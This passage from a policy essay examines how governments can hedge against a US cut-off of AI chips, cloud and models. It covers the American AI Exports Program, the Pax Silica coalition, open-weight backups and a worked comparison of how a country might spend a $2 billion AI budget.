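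President Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort to develop trustworthy AI. India had approved its own AI programme, worth about $1.25 billion, in 2024. Japan publicly moved towards closer cooperation with the United States. Its foreign ministry published an American-led statement on AI cooperation, and in November both Japan and India signed a further declaration with the United States.

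Most of this money and lawmaking predates the order, so the order can't have caused it, though it probably made the spending easier to defend. Some governments that might have turned away from Washington moved closer to it. By 24 June, with the controls still in force, the European Commission, Germany and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

### What Washington is offering

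The Trump administration wants foreign governments to buy American AI as a complete package. Its American AI Exports Program invites companies to form consortia that can supply five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the terms:

- American content should make up at least 51% of the hardware by value, though Commerce can make exceptions.
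- Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind the model. A consortium can also use a foreign open-weight model if an American-owned company deploys and supports it.
- Companies from "countries of concern", such as China, cannot join a consortium or supply its models.
- A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country.

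Under the last condition, France's Mistral could supply the model in an American package for France but not in one for Senegal.

The U.S. Department of Commerce received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it chose the first 33 packages, which American diplomats will offer to foreign buyers from a "menu", Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. These packages get faster export-control reviews and priority when Commerce refers projects for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for support for single deals without all five layers.

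The seller gets most of these benefits. Faster reviews would help a buyer in Malaysia, which needs licences, more than one in Poland. But Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor financing, and the terms don't commit the United States to keep supplying a customer. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, a ministry gains little by choosing from the menu instead of approaching the company directly.

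Pax Silica offers countries membership rather than products. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counts 25 signatories to the group's declaration by August 2026, and 35 to a separate statement on AI opportunity. Canada attended the launch as a guest (NE Global, *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*) but had not joined by August.

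Members agree to work together on minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Signatories of the AI opportunity statement "intend" to help industry expand access to computing, but they name no quantity or date (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). On 15 November, ten members, including the UAE and Qatar, went a little further with the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration provides for five working groups but creates no treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

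The coalition has little money behind it so far. In March the US State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, found few tangible results by August but still considered the coalition the best available forum for such cooperation.

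Singapore's experience shows that membership of Pax Silica gives little protection from American export controls. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. BIS announced the same day that AI chips going to Singapore would need a licence.

Joining the coalition could become more valuable if Washington began to favour its members. Some commentators have called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). However, Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Euronews report that France sees the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

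### Written promises and second suppliers

A government can ask Washington for supply terms before it needs them. It might seek 90 days' notice before a hospital loses access to an AI model, or a promise that chips already on order will arrive. Japan's 1988 nuclear agreement with the United States is a precedent. Japan needs American consent to reprocess spent fuel of American origin, and the agreement gave that consent in advance for 30 years instead of case by case.

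Washington will want something in return, such as purchases or distance from China. The best time to ask is therefore when it wants a country to sign an agreement or buy something, as it does now. European governments seem to have missed an earlier chance. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) argues that they could have negotiated early access to advanced models. The EU obtained Anthropic's Mythos about two months after the first American organisations did.

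Such a promise does not limit a government's power if its national security exception is as broad as that power. Even Japan's agreement let the United States suspend its consent on security grounds. Still, a formal agreement that has been before Congress is harder to abandon than an unpublished framework like the UAE's of May 2025.

A customer can use several suppliers without anyone's consent. In June 2026 a second American developer would have been enough, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available and Shamir considered it comparable to Fable 5. The customer has to test every service on both models and may lose a volume discount. Two American suppliers protect a customer if one of them quarrels with the administration, but not if an order covers all American developers. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said that firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of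 open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Open-weight models and owned machines

An open-weight model protects a country best if engineers have already connected it to the services that may need it. They have to download the model, adapt it to the country's language and records, and check its answers against those of the hosted model. Singapore has shown that this can be fairly cheap. In 2023 it announced a S$70 million programme to develop language models for Southeast Asia, and in 2025 the programme released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

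Backups usually fail because they are neglected. A ministry may discover during a cut-off that its backup has never handled a full day's requests, or that it runs on servers rented from an American company. The ministry could find out sooner by switching off the hosted model for a day twice a year.

If a country owns its chips, a cloud provider can't cut off its service, though others still could. But owning chips is expensive if they sit idle, and it isn't an option if the country can't get them. Under the November rule, a Malaysian ministry might get computing sooner by renting it from an American cloud company. India combines owning and renting. Private companies own more than 38,000 AI chips in India, and the government subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent them, for under a dollar an hour.

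### Buying together

Small countries can share the cost of machines and engineers. After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Europe already shares some of these costs. The EU's joint supercomputing body paid half of the around €500 million cost of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia processors.

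Shamir suggests the Eurofighter Typhoon as a model for larger projects. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed this fighter aircraft together, and none of them could easily have paid for it alone. But each country wanted its own assembly line, which raised the cost, and Germany blocked a British sale to Saudi Arabia for years before relenting in 2024. Each partner in a joint data centre might similarly gain a veto over who uses it.

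A joint order may not improve the buyers' bargaining position. While Nvidia has a waiting list, ten countries cancelling together would hurt it little more than one would. Pooling money works best for things the partners can run without further permission, such as a shared team that adapts and tests open-weight models.

### Holding something the supplier needs

The countries in the chip supply chain have the most bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Shamir doubts that the United States can keep restricting models while it depends on its allies for components, talent and revenue.

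But using such leverage is risky. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against the company, and South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support. The leverage also weakens with use. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers need. The Korean factories kept running, partly by finding other suppliers, and some Japanese producers lost sales. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

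A country outside the chip industry could offer electricity and quick building permits. Computing is scarce enough that Anthropic agreed in May to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity. Hosting an American developer's servers would make a cut-off more expensive for the developer, which might then lobby against it, though the country still would not control the models on those servers. This strategy fails if the developer can easily move elsewhere or officials ignore its objections, as they did in June. Expertise offers even less protection. Britain has some of the world's best testers of AI models, but its institute reportedly lost access anyway.

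### Depending only where it is safe

A government can also choose where to accept dependence. If a tax office lost access to the hosted model it uses to draft letters, staff could go back to writing them by hand, but an ambulance service that uses one to decide which calls are urgent would need a backup that works immediately. Officials would list the services that use AI, estimate the harm if each lost access, and pay for protection only where the harm is serious.

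The Commission's draft law on cloud computing partly follows this logic. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty, and the rest would be open to all suppliers. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who wants more public buying from European companies, called the whole package "very feeble". Covering 10% of contracts may be enough to keep services running if they are the right contracts, but it would do much less to help European cloud companies grow.

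This is the cheapest option, and it is easiest to adopt early. Shamir points out that European administrations have not yet built American models deeply into their work. But the list can go out of date. For example, a drafting tool may gradually become the only place where a hospital keeps its summaries of patients' records, without anyone moving it to the protected group.

### How should a country spend $2 billion?

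Suppose a country of 20 million people has $2 billion to spend on AI over four years. It can build its own data centre, sign cloud contracts with an American company, or run its essential services on open-weight models on its own machines and rent computing for everything else. Suppose also that American supply of chips, cloud computing and models stops after the first year. For simplicity, all three options are running from the start, although a new data centre would take about two years to build.

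If the government builds its own data centre, it spends $1.6 billion on construction and chips and keeps $400 million for electricity, repairs and staff. At Stargate UAE's estimated cost of $37.9 billion a gigawatt, the $1.6 billion buys 42 megawatts, enough for about 21,000 chips. A site this small would probably cost more per megawatt.

**Cloud contracts.** At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, renting one chip for four years costs about $105,000, so $2 billion pays for 19,000 chips. Renting and owning therefore give the country similar amounts of computing. The choice depends heavily on how busy the machines are, because an owner pays for idle hours:

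cost per useful hour = $2 billion ÷ (21,000 chips × 35,040 hours × share of time in use)

Each chip-hour costs $2.70 if the chips are always in use and about $5.40 if they are in use half the time. Owning is cheaper than renting only if the chips are busy more than 90% of the time, though the owner also has a building and some ageing machines left at the end. Few governments could keep 21,000 chips that busy without selling computing to companies.

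To protect essential services, the government spends $200 million on 2,000 chips in two small data centres and $400 million on engineers, electricity and testing. These services need 1,500 of the chips, and the other 500 are spares. The remaining $1.4 billion rents about 13,000 chips for everything else.

The table uses the earlier assumptions that new chips double in efficiency every two years and that an owner without spare parts loses about 9% of its machines a year.

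| Time since the cut-off | Own data centre | Cloud contracts | Protected essential services |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | All 21,000 chips run, but services built on American models stop | Nothing from the contracts; up to $1.5 billion unspent | Essential services run; the rest stop; up to $1.05 billion unspent for cloud |
| One year | About 19,000 chips; most services have moved to open-weight models | Whatever the country has found elsewhere | Essential services run, perhaps on better models |
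| Three years | About 16,000 chips, now four years old and doing 25% as much work per megawatt as new ones | Whatever the country has found elsewhere | About 1,500 chips, still enough for essential services |

The data centre plan does badly on the first day of a cut-off. Engineers can load an open-weight model within days, but connecting it to a hospital's records and checking its answers could take months. In an 18-day cut-off like the one in June, the country might still be moving its services when access returned. If the cut-off lasted a year, the country would have far more working computing than under either of the other plans.

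The cloud customer loses its service but keeps the money it has not yet paid, so it should avoid paying years in advance for a discount. It could try to spend the unpaid $1.5 billion on Huawei's cloud or a European company's chips, if the order left those available. If Washington cut off only the models, the customer could also run an open-weight model on the chips it was renting, though it would face the same months of testing.

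For most countries, protecting essential services is the best of the three options. It keeps hospitals and emergency services running throughout, for less than a third of the budget. The large data centre is better for a country that can keep the chips busy or has good reason to fear a cut-off lasting years. Cloud contracts alone make sense for a country that has not yet put AI into any essential service.

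### Is seeking independence a waste of money?

Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Many of these must duplicate one another. He cites a joint report in which researchers at Brookings and other institutions found that no country, not even the United States or China, can develop AI entirely alone. They recommended "managed interdependence", in which a country seeks control only where it is useful and feasible.

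The sums support this view. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, yet Shamir notes that its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, Meta would spend the invented country's whole four-year budget in about six days. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation quoted by Nolan, doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. She would rather see Europe develop smaller models and work with like-minded countries. On this view, relying on a dependable ally's frontier models is better value than trying to build them.

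But a buyer cannot make its ally reliable. Kerry thinks the June order badly damaged trust, and compares it with the uproar in 2013 over American surveillance of the internet. President Obama told the public at the time that one surveillance programme did not apply to American citizens, which alarmed foreigners. His administration later added safeguards for them. Even so, the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

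American officials would answer that they were protecting their allies too. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said the careful release of advanced models was meant to keep friends and partners from being attacked (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). That is a fair reason to delay a dangerous model, but it does not help a hospital that already relies on one.

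The cost of a fallback can be set against the risk. In the invented country, protecting the essential services costs $600 million, while renting 2,000 chips for them would cost about $210 million. The protection therefore adds at most $390 million over four years, or about $100 million a year. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off is higher than:

yearly cost of protection ÷ loss from a cut-off

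If losing the essential services would cost the country $2 billion, a 5% chance of losing them each year is enough to justify an alternative to renting. If it would cost only $200 million, the chance would have to be 50%, so the government should rent and accept the risk. The only publicly known worldwide cut-off lasted 18 days, so a $2 billion loss would require either a much longer interruption or services that cannot stop even briefly.

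The case against independence is therefore strong for a mid-sized country that wants to build its own frontier model, but weak for one that wants a backup for its ambulance service. A country with a working backup can still join Pax Silica and buy American models for everything else, and it would lose less by refusing an American demand.
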